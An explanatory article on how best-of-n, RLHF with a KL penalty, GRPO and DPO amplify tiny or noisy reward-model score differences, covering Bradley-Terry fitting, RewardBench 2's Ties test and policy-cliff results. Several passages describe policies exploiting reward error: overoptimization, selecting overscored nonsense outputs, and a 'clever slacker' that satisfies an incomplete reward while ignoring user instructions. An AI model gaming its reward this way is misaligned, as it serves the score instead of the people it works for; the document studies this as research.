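# Strong optimizers acting on tiny or noisy preference differences

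## What are near-ties in learned preferences, and what makes an optimizer strong?

Developers often train or steer AI systems with a learned score. People, or sometimes other AI systems, compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score outputs, and an optimizer then shifts the system toward outputs with high scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known version of this procedure. Many outputs are almost equally good, but the reward model still gives them slightly different scores, and part or sometimes all of that difference is error.

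*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for reward models, gives the example of the request "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. Suppose a reward model scores "red" at 0.71 and "green" at 0.70. Neither answer is better, but a program that always returns the top-scoring answer will return "red" every time. A gentler method might make "red" slightly more common and still return the other colors. The outcome depends on how much of the score gap reflects a real difference in quality and on how the optimizer responds to the gap.

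The optimizer works with a score called a proxy reward, which equals an output's true value (how good it is by the standard the designers care about) plus some error. Outputs form a near-tie when the difference between their true values is small compared with that error.

### How comparisons become a score

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that A wins against B is A's share of their combined strength. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

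P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the result. If A scores 0.1 higher than B, it has a 52.5% chance of winning the comparison, and if it scores 2 higher, it has an 88% chance. For "red" and "green" the chance is 50.2%. These percentages measure how often A wins, not how much better it is. A 52.5% preference can mean that nearly all raters are close to indifferent, or that slightly more than half strongly favor A and the rest strongly favor B.

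Training fits the scores to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. The loss for each pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which shrinks as the gap between the two scores grows. If many raters judged the same pair, the best-fitting gap would be the logarithm of the odds, so 52 votes against 48 would give a gap of 0.08. But the data usually include only a winner and a loser for each pair. Even when raters grade the strength of their preference, Lambert says the most common practice is to reduce the grade to "chosen" and "rejected". A rater who hesitated before choosing "red" over "green" therefore leaves the same record as one who chose "red" over "brown".

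A reward model can still learn that two answers are close if conflicting choices on similar pairs cancel out, but this takes a lot of data. Distinguishing a 52.5% preference from an even split at the 95% confidence level takes about 1,500 independent comparisons, while an 88% preference takes only about seven.

### What a small gap can mean

Someone who sees only the scores 0.71 and 0.70 can't tell how much the answers really differ. The answers may have the same true value, as "red" and "green" do, so the gap is entirely error and either choice is fine. One answer may really be slightly better, such as a summary that includes a minor date an otherwise identical one omits. Or error may have hidden or reversed a difference that matters. For instance, a reward model that gives extra credit for length can score a long, muddled explanation as high as a short, clear one.

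A simple model of error shows how often the order comes out wrong. Let A's true value exceed B's by Δ, and let each proxy reward equal the true value plus an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two errors has standard deviation √2σ, and B outscores A whenever that difference favors B by more than Δ. This happens with probability

P(wrong order) = Φ(−Δ / (√2σ)),

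where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, the reward model ranks 44% of pairs wrongly at Δ = 0.1 and 8% at Δ = 1. The table sets these error rates beside the Bradley-Terry percentages. Its last column multiplies the gap by the chance of a wrong order, which gives the average true value lost by trusting the scores.

| True gap Δ | Comparisons that the better output wins | Wrong order in the scores (σ = 0.5) | Average value lost per pair |
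|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 49% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 44% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 24% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 73% | 8% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.2% | 0.005 |

The two percentage columns measure different things. At a gap of 1, 27% of single human judgments go against the better output, but a score that pools many judgments can be more accurate than any one of them. The last column shows that mistakes between near-equal outputs are the most frequent but do little harm. The average loss is largest at gaps of about σ. A near-tie is therefore almost harmless in a single choice. It becomes a problem when the errors favor the same kind of output across thousands of prompts, when a strong optimizer searches many candidates and picks the one whose score is most inflated by error (the optimizer's curse), or when the designers wanted variety.

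The formula assumes independent errors. Two nearly identical texts probably share much of their error, which cancels out of the comparison. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the chance of a wrong order at Δ = 0.1 falls from 44% to 33%. Errors also don't always behave like Gaussian noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) takes true reward plus independent noise as its simplest case of an imperfect proxy. If both are Gaussian, a higher proxy reward always implies a higher expected true reward. But in the paper's experiments, which used the scores of a large reward model as the ground truth, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimization went on. The formula is therefore a better guide to ordinary samples than to the extreme outputs that heavy optimization can reach.

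### The optimizers and their strength

The simplest optimizer returns the option with the highest proxy reward from a given list. Only the length of the list can be adjusted.

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a model, scores them all and returns the top one, without changing the model's weights. A larger n means stronger optimization. Researchers often measure how far an optimizer has moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, the model before optimization. The divergence is zero when the two distributions over outputs are the same and grows as they differ more. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.6 at n = 4, 1.8 at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. At n = 60,000, the largest n they used, it is still only about 10.

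Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The policy, meaning the model under optimization seen as a probability distribution over outputs, produces answers; the reward model scores them; and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. To limit drift, developers commonly subtract a KL penalty with strength β, so that training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference model π_ref. Lambert derives the best possible policy under this objective. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Up to a constant, that average is the KL divergence between π and the distribution

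π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so this distribution is the optimum. It multiplies the reference model's odds of "red" against "green" by exp(0.01/β), which is about 1.1 at β = 0.1 and 2.7 at β = 0.01. A smaller β means stronger optimization, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring output.

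Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the number of steps matters too. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps without a penalty. They found that adding a penalty affected the true reward much as stopping early did, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, so a KL divergence of 6 does not indicate the same strength in both methods.

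Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, it samples a group of outputs, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the output's advantage, determines how strongly the training step raises or lowers that output's probability. More steps and a smaller β again make the optimization stronger. But GRPO's penalty differs slightly from the one above, and Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the exponential formula does not describe the policy GRPO settles on.

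Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. Solving the exponential formula for r gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt, and DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. Training on recorded pairs then raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. DPO becomes stronger with more training and with a smaller β, since at a smaller β the same gap in implied reward requires a larger shift in probability.

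### Order or size

How much a gap of 0.01 counts depends mainly on whether a method uses the order of the scores or their size. Taking the maximum and best-of-n use only the order. Gao and colleagues point out that rescaling the scores does not affect best-of-n, and the same is true of any other change that preserves the ranking. If "red" scores higher than "green", it wins whether the gap is 0.01 or 10. The benefit is that these methods need only a correct ranking. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, however close together its scores are. In a near-tie, however, the ranking is not much better than chance, but these methods still follow it completely.

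DPO also learns from the order of responses, which it takes from the raters' choices. Lambert notes that it gives every preference pair equal weight. At the start of training, while the policy still equals the reference model, a hesitant choice of "red" over "green" gets the same weight as a choice of a right answer over a wrong one. Later the weight falls for pairs that the policy already fits. Only conflicting choices on the same or similar pairs can teach the policy that the two colors are equally good.

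Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the size of differences in reward. Razin and colleagues proved that policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for this training, learn slowly when a reward model gives similar scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. To test this, they compressed the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model without changing their order, then used it to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. The true reward rose much more slowly than with reward models that spread their scores more widely, even though those models ordered at most 66% of the policy's own output pairs correctly.

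A near-tie is therefore a weak signal at first under this kind of training. It may not stay weak, since the experiments covered only a few passes over the data, and with a small β the optimum can lie far from the starting point. A gap of 0.01 is also small only relative to β or to the other gaps in training. Gao and colleagues expected rescaling all the scores to make little difference to their penalty-free reinforcement learning runs, because Adam, the algorithm that computed the weight updates, adjusts to the scale of the loss.

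GRPO can behave either way, depending on the group. Vojnovic and Yun show that with two outputs per group, the advantage is the sign of the difference in reward. "Red" at 0.71 gets +1 and "green" at 0.70 gets −1, just as they would at 10 and 0. If the two scores were equal, both advantages would be zero, so an arbitrarily small error in the scores can turn no update into a full-sized one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) confirms the result for pairs and finds that larger groups add another distortion, which does not steadily grow or shrink as group size increases.

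In a larger group, the effect of a small score difference depends on the other outputs' scores. If "red" and "green" are grouped with two wrong answers that score −2 each, their advantages become 1.004 and 0.996, so training pushes both colors up almost equally. If "red" at 0.71 is grouped with three other correct colors at 0.70, the advantages are 1.73 for "red" and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if "red" were the only correct answer. Near-ties therefore affect GRPO most on prompts where the policy already does well and every sampled answer is good.

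Several research groups have run into this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained image generators and saw scores climb while the pictures turned oversaturated or unnaturally dark. They blame an "illusory advantage," which arises when the reward model gives similar images tightly clustered scores and the division magnifies the small gaps. They instead replace each image's score with the share of pairwise comparisons it wins within its group. This helps if direct comparisons are more reliable than small score gaps, as they argue, but forced choices between equally good images still produce winners and losers.

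*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case from recommender systems, where the reward is the share of people who named a recommended item. An item named by one person in 40 can earn the same advantage as one named by all 40. The paper treats this as a worst case because one such model trained normally once the researchers also controlled the length of its recommendation lists. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a general lower bound on the error in GRPO's update when the rewards for a prompt contain noise. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards.

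Dropping the division makes the size of score differences matter again. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as what separates GRPO from Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean. Under Dr. GRPO, the pair "red" and "green" would get advantages of +0.005 and −0.005. Lambert gives a reason for keeping the division. On the hardest prompts, only one or two sampled answers may be correct, and the division strengthens what the model learns from them. That argument assumes the differences within a group are real, which is a safer assumption for math answers that a program has checked than for a learned score on several good replies.

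## How well do reward models judge close comparisons?

Errors on close pairs start with the people who label them. The labelers who compared outputs for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When Anthropic trained a helpful and harmless assistant the same year, its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. These averages mix easy pairs with near-ties, where agreement should be much lower. If each rater independently prefers A with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under the Bradley-Terry model, they agree 79% of the time at a score gap of 2, 61% at 1 and 50.1% at 0.1, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

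In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected unusually many judgments on questions with no single right answer. They took 50 real requests to chatbots, made ten pairs of responses for each, and had 25 people judge every pair. By comparison, they cite HelpSteer3, a well-known preference dataset, as having about three annotators per item. Even 25 votes are far too few to settle a near-tie, and the annotators often disagreed. On some pairs, their votes spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other.

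### What a forced choice records

Human judges often disagree about whether two answers are tied. In MT-Bench, a 2023 set of test conversations, two human judges gave the same verdict 81% of the time when both named a winner, but only 63% of the time when "tie" counted as a verdict. Many annotation tasks don't allow ties, so an annotator who finds two answers equal still has to pick a winner.

When two answers are equally good, annotators' random picks cancel out over many comparisons, but habits such as choosing the longer answer don't. If annotators break ties in favor of the longer answer 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, even though the true values are equal. Collecting more votes only makes the estimate of that false gap more precise.

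Random choices also do harm when each pair gets only a few votes. Three forced votes can't split evenly, and when the two responses are exactly tied in quality, all three votes agree a quarter of the time. The data then look the same as for a pair with an obvious winner.

### How one comparison can produce an infinite gap

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an extreme example with three options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option 3 wins that single comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27.

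The thousand votes keep the estimated gap between options 1 and 2 close to its true value, but option 3's score depends on a single comparison with option 1. If option 3 won, the loss for that pair is log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the amount by which option 3 outscores option 1. The loss is 0.31 at g = 1, 0.007 at g = 5 and 0.00005 at g = 10. It keeps shrinking as g grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. An optimizer without a KL penalty then returns option 3 every time and earns a true reward of 0, when it could have earned 1. In the other 73% of cases, option 1 wins and the order is right, but the fitted gap is still infinite.

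In practice, the loss flattens as the reward gap g grows, and training stops while the gap is still finite. A finite gap can still do damage. With g = 5 and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of option 3 against option 1 by e⁵⁰.

More data solves the problem only if it covers the neglected options. For a fixed mix of comparisons, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as the dataset grows. But Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-option problem in which the failure occurs with probability at least 0.09. In that problem, each of the n comparisons has a 1/n chance of involving option 3. Option 3 appears exactly once with probability of about 0.37 and wins that comparison with probability 0.27, so the probability of both is roughly 0.10.

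The problem is worse for an exact tie than in this example. If annotators compare two equally good options only once, the best-fitting gap between their scores is always infinite, and chance decides which option it favors. This argument assumes that each option's score can be set independently. A neural network computes all its scores with the same weights, so what it learns from similar pairs limits the gap. Developers have also commonly trained reward models for only one pass over the data, because performance on new pairs tended to get worse after that. Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the recorded labels with the model's own predicted probabilities, which reduces the influence of pairs that annotators rarely compared.

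### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues used the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 to test directly whether trained reward models treat equally good answers as equal. They wrote its 102 prompts with some help from AI models and checked them by hand. Each prompt comes with several correct answers and several wrong ones.

The score combines two conditions. Every correct answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups must be wider than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose a reward model scores the seven colors of the rainbow between 0.60 and 0.71, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, "brown", at 0.55. The model meets the first condition but fails the second, because the gap between the groups (0.05) is narrower than the spread among the correct answers (0.11). If "brown" scored 0.40, the model would meet both.

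Since the second condition compares two gaps, multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the result. A reward model can therefore pass with "red" 2 points above "green", as long as the wrong answers are far enough below. It can also pass while always ranking "red" first. A high Ties score means that a reward model separates right answers from wrong ones more than it separates right answers from each other, but the differences between right answers may still be large enough for an optimizer to act on.

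Among the 25 leading models that Malik and colleagues listed in 2025, Ties scores ranged from 60.6 to 88.3 out of 100. The list included both reward models and LM judges, which are general language models prompted to grade answers. A high overall score did not guarantee a high Ties score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 75.4 across the benchmark's six subsets but scored 67.2 on Ties, while GPT-4.1 averaged 72.3 and scored 85.4. Coarse ratings may help some judges on Ties. Malik and colleagues asked judges for ratings from 1 to 10 and noticed that they tended to give several candidates the same rating. Equal ratings are right for "red" and "green", but they also hide small but real differences between other answers.

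The researchers trained about 120 reward models of their own and found that size and training data both affected the score. With the same training data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 76.4 with 8 billion parameters and 88.3 with 70 billion. But one built on the small Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 87.6 after training on two preference datasets together, while the best versions trained on each dataset alone scored 62.4 and 56.0.

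Longer training had mixed effects on one model's Ties score. At the highest learning rate tested, the score fell from 40.3 after one pass over the data to 31.1 after three. At two lower rates it rose with each pass, in one case from 51.7 to 58.2. The fall is consistent with the worry that aggressive training inflates gaps between equal answers, but accuracy on several other subsets also fell, so general overfitting may explain it.

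Later scores are only a little higher. *VERA* (2026), a paper on LM judges, lists published Ties results of 90.1 and 90.6 for two LMUnit models. *EnGRICH* (2026) leaves out the 102 Ties prompts, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) does too because they don't fit its setup. The judges that *VERA* trains pick one answer from a list instead of scoring each, so they can't indicate that two answers are equally good, and their results are not comparable with the published ones. For RewardBench 2 as a whole, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

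### Open-ended answers of similar quality

The Ties prompts have clearly right and wrong answers, whereas the quality of a poem or a slogan is a matter of degree and taste. Jiang and colleagues provide the main evidence on how reward models judge this kind of writing. Besides the comparisons, they collected 25 ratings on a five-point scale for each of 750 responses. They then measured how well the average rating correlated with the scores of six top-ranked reward models, the grades of four LM judges, and the probability that each of 56 language models assigned to the text.

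To isolate responses of similar quality, they dropped those with unusually high or low ratings, using stricter and looser cutoffs. For comparisons, they kept the pairs that the most annotators had called similar. In both cases, correlations with human judgment fell significantly for reward models and judges. The result held when they selected the subsets in other ways.

Some of this drop occurs because a correlation falls when the true values lie closer together, even if the errors stay the same size. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.45 when the standard deviation of the true values shrinks from 1 to 0.25. The result therefore shows that reward models' scores predict less well which of several close answers people prefer, but not that the models make larger errors on those answers.

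Jiang and colleagues also argue that reward models give diverging scores to answers that people like equally well. A low correlation can't establish this, because a model's scores could also correlate poorly with the ratings if it scored all such answers nearly the same. Establishing it would require comparing the spread of those scores with the score gaps between clearly better and clearly worse answers, as the Ties test does.

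Correlations also fell on responses that divided the annotators, though these are not necessarily near-ties. If half the raters give a story 5 and the other half give it 1, it has the same average as a story everyone rates 3, and a reward model with a single output cannot express the difference. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the original paper's better-known claims about how similar language models' outputs are, but the three claims it examines do not include the findings on reward models and judges.

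### Rounding, padding and other numerical noise

A reward model can also score the same text differently from one run to the next. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* starts with a bug report in which one reward model agreed with the labels in a preference dataset 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0% of the time, depending only on whether the software processed one, two or three items at once.

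Software bugs caused part of the variation. When one model received five copies of the same text in one batch, its scores ranged from −2.74 to −1.98 because its code handled batches incorrectly. In another case, the software cut off the end of long texts, including the marker at which the model computes its score.

A smaller variation remained after the researchers stopped this truncation and changed which side of short texts the software pads to match longer ones. On 985 pairs, the accuracy of a strong reward model rose from 76.4% to 77.6% as the batch size went from 1 to 20, a net change of 11 pairs. Computers round numbers at each step of a calculation, and batch size and padding can affect how the rounding errors build up. Higher precision reduced the variation but didn't remove it. Interconnects describes an error of 1–3% as unavoidable on most accuracy results of this kind.

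The number format of the final score also limits how small a difference between scores can be. In half precision, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 4 and 8 come in steps of about 0.004. In bfloat16, another popular format, the steps are about 0.03, so two scores in that range cannot differ by 0.01.

Noise of this size can flip a pair only if the two scores are already close. Interconnects suggests that models with smaller average gaps between chosen and rejected answers should therefore be more sensitive, but its own figures don't show this clearly. The strong model had an average gap of 2.6 and a net change of 11 pairs, while an older model with an average gap of 0.8 had a net change of 10. However, flips in opposite directions cancel out in these net figures, and the test did not match the flips to the gaps of individual pairs.

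### Why accuracy on test pairs is a poor guide to optimized behavior

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the result of optimization. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, treated each in turn as the true reward, and optimized a policy against each of the others. Accuracy had a rank correlation with the outcome of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

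Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but an optimizer selects the outputs with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it gives a very high score to one rare kind of bad answer, which makes up 1% of a policy's outputs. Only about 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so accuracy stays near 98%. Yet in best-of-100 sampling, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate is such an answer, and it will then be selected. A second reward model might make many more mistakes but do almost no harm, because all of them are between nearly equal answers.

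Wen and colleagues found signs that it matters whether a reward model makes its errors on good or poor answers. The most informative test pairs for best-of-n compared a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO, which pushed the policy further, compared a very good answer with a middling one.

How well RewardBench 2 scores predict performance also depends on the optimizer. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and performance under best-of-16 sampling. Under PPO, nine reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on a set of other tests. The reward model with the highest benchmark score in the PPO experiment, 72.9, produced a policy that averaged 54.5, barely above the starting model's 54.1. That reward model was built on a different base model from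 the policy, and Malik and colleagues found that this mismatch hurt PPO far more than a mediocre benchmark score did.

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports a more favorable result for accuracy, at least on tests of correctness. Accuracy on those tests correlated well with what people preferred after training. In the experiment, described in LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations*, nine reward models each picked preferred responses to 8,000 prompts. LMArena then used DPO to train a copy of one small model on each set of picks, and visitors to its website cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. DPO learns only from the order of responses, which may be why a measure of correct ordering did well here.

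The choice of test pairs can matter as much as the choice of optimizer. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 reward models on math problems, where a program can check the answers. They generated 1,024 solutions per problem and plotted proxy reward and true accuracy as best-of-n chose from increasingly many of them. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-accuracy curve. This measure tracked performance under both best-of-n and PPO, but computing it for one reward model takes more than 500,000 model runs, so they looked for the closest match among 16 tests that need less computation. The table gives r², the share of the variation in overoptimization that a test explains, for six of these tests with one of the two policy models.

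| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| One, written by a person | One from a random model | 0.25 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 0.94 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.94 |

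The first row uses the design of the math section in the original RewardBench, and Kim and colleagues learned almost nothing from it. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words), while the machine-written ones averaged 407 and spelled out every step. A reward model could often tell the two apart by length or style without judging the mathematics. After GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, correctness was the main remaining difference from another model's wrong solution, and r² rose from 0.25 to 0.82. Kim and colleagues therefore advise minimizing every difference between the chosen and rejected responses except correctness. They also recommend using several responses per problem from a wide range of models. Restyling a single response worked much less well. When three restyled wrong answers from GPT-4o replaced three from random models, r² dropped from 0.92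 to 0.21.

The answers in such pairs look alike, but one is right and the other wrong, so they are not near-ties. These pairs test whether a reward model detects a large difference in value between similar texts. The Ties prompts test whether its scores stay close when answers differ in wording or content that doesn't affect their value. A reward model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Kim and colleagues also caution against choosing a test only for how well it tracks overoptimization, because the designs that tracked it most closely were not the best predictors of performance under PPO. One design had an r² near 0.9 for overoptimization and 0.74 for PPO performance, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO performance.

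## Why can a tiny reward difference change behavior so much?

If every score is nearly right, an optimizer that trusts the scores loses little. Suppose the proxy reward r̂ differs from the true value r by at most ε on every output. Let y* be the output with the highest true value and ŷ the output with the highest proxy reward. Then

r(y*) ≤ r̂(y*) + ε ≤ r̂(ŷ) + ε, and

r̂(ŷ) + ε ≤ r(ŷ) + 2ε.

The middle inequality holds because no output has a higher proxy reward than ŷ, and the others follow from the limit on the error. Choosing ŷ therefore loses at most 2ε of true value. If every score is within 0.02 of the truth, the loss is at most 0.04, no matter how many answers the optimizer chooses from. The loss reaches 0.04 only if the best answer's score is 0.02 too low and the chosen answer's is 0.02 too high.

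The same proof covers reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A policy's expected proxy reward is an average over outputs, so it is also within ε of the policy's expected true value. The penalty is the same whether the objective uses the proxy or the true value. The policy that maximizes expected proxy reward minus the penalty therefore falls at most 2ε short of the best achievable expected true value minus the penalty.

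### What the bound leaves out

The ε in this proof is the largest error on any output the optimizer can reach. Suppose a reward model overscores one nonsense string in a million by 5 points and scores everything else correctly. Its average error is 0.000005, but ε is 5, so the bound allows a loss of 10. A strong enough optimizer would find that string. How quickly it does depends partly on how heavy-tailed the errors are.

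The bound also guarantees little if the reward omits something the designers care about, because the omission counts as error. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, calls one result of such an omission a "clever slacker." If the reward depends only on the final answer, two solutions with the same answer score equally even if only one follows the user's formatting instructions. Xu proves that a policy trained on an incomplete reward is suboptimal for the complete reward if it ever reaches a situation where some action is optimal for the training reward and does better on the missing part than the policy's usual behavior.

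For example, Xu cites experiments that trained four Qwen models to reason better about math. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of its answers that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. That share also fell for the other three models. A tie in the reward explains why training didn't protect instruction following, but not why instruction following got worse in all four models. Something else, such as a reasoning style that made instructions harder to follow, probably broke the tie.

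Finally, the proof applies to one output at a time. The value of a million answers is not the sum of their individual values if the answers affect one another or if people want variety. Suppose a town has two equally good plumbers and a chatbot's reward model scores one of them 0.01 higher. An optimizer that always picks the top score recommends that plumber to everyone. No single recommendation is worse than the alternative, but the other plumber loses all the business that comes through the chatbot, and customers may wait longer for the first.

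### How the best policy can jump

Behavior can change a lot even when the loss of value is limited. Xu's paper treats the two separately. It models writing as a series of choices in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. The value of an action, Q*, is the total reward from taking it and then choosing optimally, with future rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

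Suppose two reward functions differ by at most ε at every step, and let D be the largest difference between their optimal values. The current reward contributes at most ε to D, and the future, discounted by γ, contributes at most γD. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives D ≤ ε/(1 − γ). This means the optimal value is Lipschitz continuous in the reward, with constant 1/(1 − γ). The constant is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If a reward model scores only the finished answer, as is usual in RLHF, the errors don't add up over steps and the difference is at most ε.

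A tiny change in reward can completely change the optimal policy. Suppose "red" and "green" have the same reward and the policy always answers "red." If the reward for "green" then rises by any amount, even a billionth, "green" becomes the only optimal answer and its probability goes from 0 to 1.

The construction is harder for longer texts because changing one reward also changes the value of earlier choices. Xu starts with two actions tied for best and raises the value of the second by ε, leaving the values of the other tied actions unchanged. In the Bellman equation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. Xu solves this equation for the rewards that produce the new values, and shows that they differ from the old rewards by at most (1 + γ)ε. The second action is now the unique best choice, however small ε is.

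Behavior still jumps if the optimizer chooses at random among tied actions. If m actions tie, each has a probability of 1/m. When a tiny reward difference breaks the tie in favor of one action, that action's probability rises to 1, so (m − 1)/m of the probability moves. If the actions are naming one of the seven colors of the rainbow, that is about 86%.

The optimal policy is stable away from a tie. In a one-step choice, if the best option leads by g, it stays best as long as each score changes by less than g/2. Learned rewards rarely tie exactly, but their leads can be small. A lead of 0.01 can reverse if each score moves by slightly more than 0.005, and retraining the reward model on slightly different data could easily move the scores that much. Exact ties are common when a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because all correct solutions then earn the same reward.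 Xu expects the cliffs to be more severe in training with such rewards.

The paper relies on the old mathematical fact that the highest value of a function can change smoothly while the input that produces it jumps. Xu's contribution is to apply this fact to language models. The result is consistent with the 2ε bound, because the old and new answers have the same proxy reward at the moment of the jump. The jump does harm only if the answers differ in a way the proxy reward doesn't measure, or if switching is itself harmful.

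### Small rewards as deliberate tie-breakers

Developers can use the same sensitivity to get the behavior they want. Xu proves that for any two tied actions, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either one strictly better. A small bonus can therefore select the right format among equally correct answers, and a small length penalty can select the shortest correct solution.

One example is a method for controlling how long a model reasons before it answers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for every token by which the response misses the length requested in the prompt. Missing by 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.03, which is enough to favor correct answers closer to the requested length but small next to the reward of 1 for being correct. Xu reports that the trained models learned to follow the requested lengths and solved more math problems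 than a baseline with a hard token limit.

The length penalty only breaks ties while it stays smaller than the differences that matter. A correct answer that misses its target by 3,400 tokens gets −0.02, less than a wrong answer of the right length. With 0/1 rewards, designers can prevent this by keeping the total penalty below 1. A learned score has no such safe range, because the gap between good and bad answers has no minimum. A bonus of 0.01 for good formatting would break ties between equally good answers, but it would also override any real difference in quality smaller than 0.01. An accidental bias of 0.01 toward some format would have the same effect.

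### How much an entropy bonus or a KL penalty helps

One way to smooth the jump is to reward the policy for spreading out its probability. An entropy bonus of strength α does this, and the best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q includes future bonuses. Xu proves that if two reward functions differ by at most ε, the share of probability that moves between their best policies is at most

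ε / (2α(1 − γ)).

The proof first shows that the values, including the bonuses, still change by at most ε/(1 − γ). It then shows that changing the values by d moves at most d/(2α) of the probability.

γ has no effect in a one-step choice. If two colors start with equal scores and one score rises by 0.01 while the other falls by 0.01, at most 5% of the probability moves at α = 0.1. At α = 0.001, the formula's limit is 500%, so it no longer constrains the change. The policy still changes continuously, but so steeply that the change is almost a jump.

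The drawback of a larger α is that the policy keeps giving lower-scoring answers. At α = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.1 below the only alternative still appears 27% of the time. In a one-step choice among N options, the policy loses at most α log N of proxy reward on average, which is the largest bonus available. For seven options at α = 0.1, that limit is 0.19. Xu warns that the lower-scoring answers may include subtly false ones that the reward model barely penalizes. More randomness makes the policy less sensitive to small reward gaps, whether they are errors or real differences.

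A KL penalty smooths the policy in the same way, with β in place of α, but it pulls toward the reference model's probabilities instead of equal ones. The table shows the earlier factor, exp(gap/β), for a gap of 0.01. The last column gives the gap needed to turn an even split into 90% "red."

| β | Factor applied to the odds | Share of "red," starting from 50% | Gap needed for 90% "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
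| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 0.0022 |

At β = 0.001, even an answer that the reference model gives a thousand times less often than the alternative ends up 22 times as common as the alternative.

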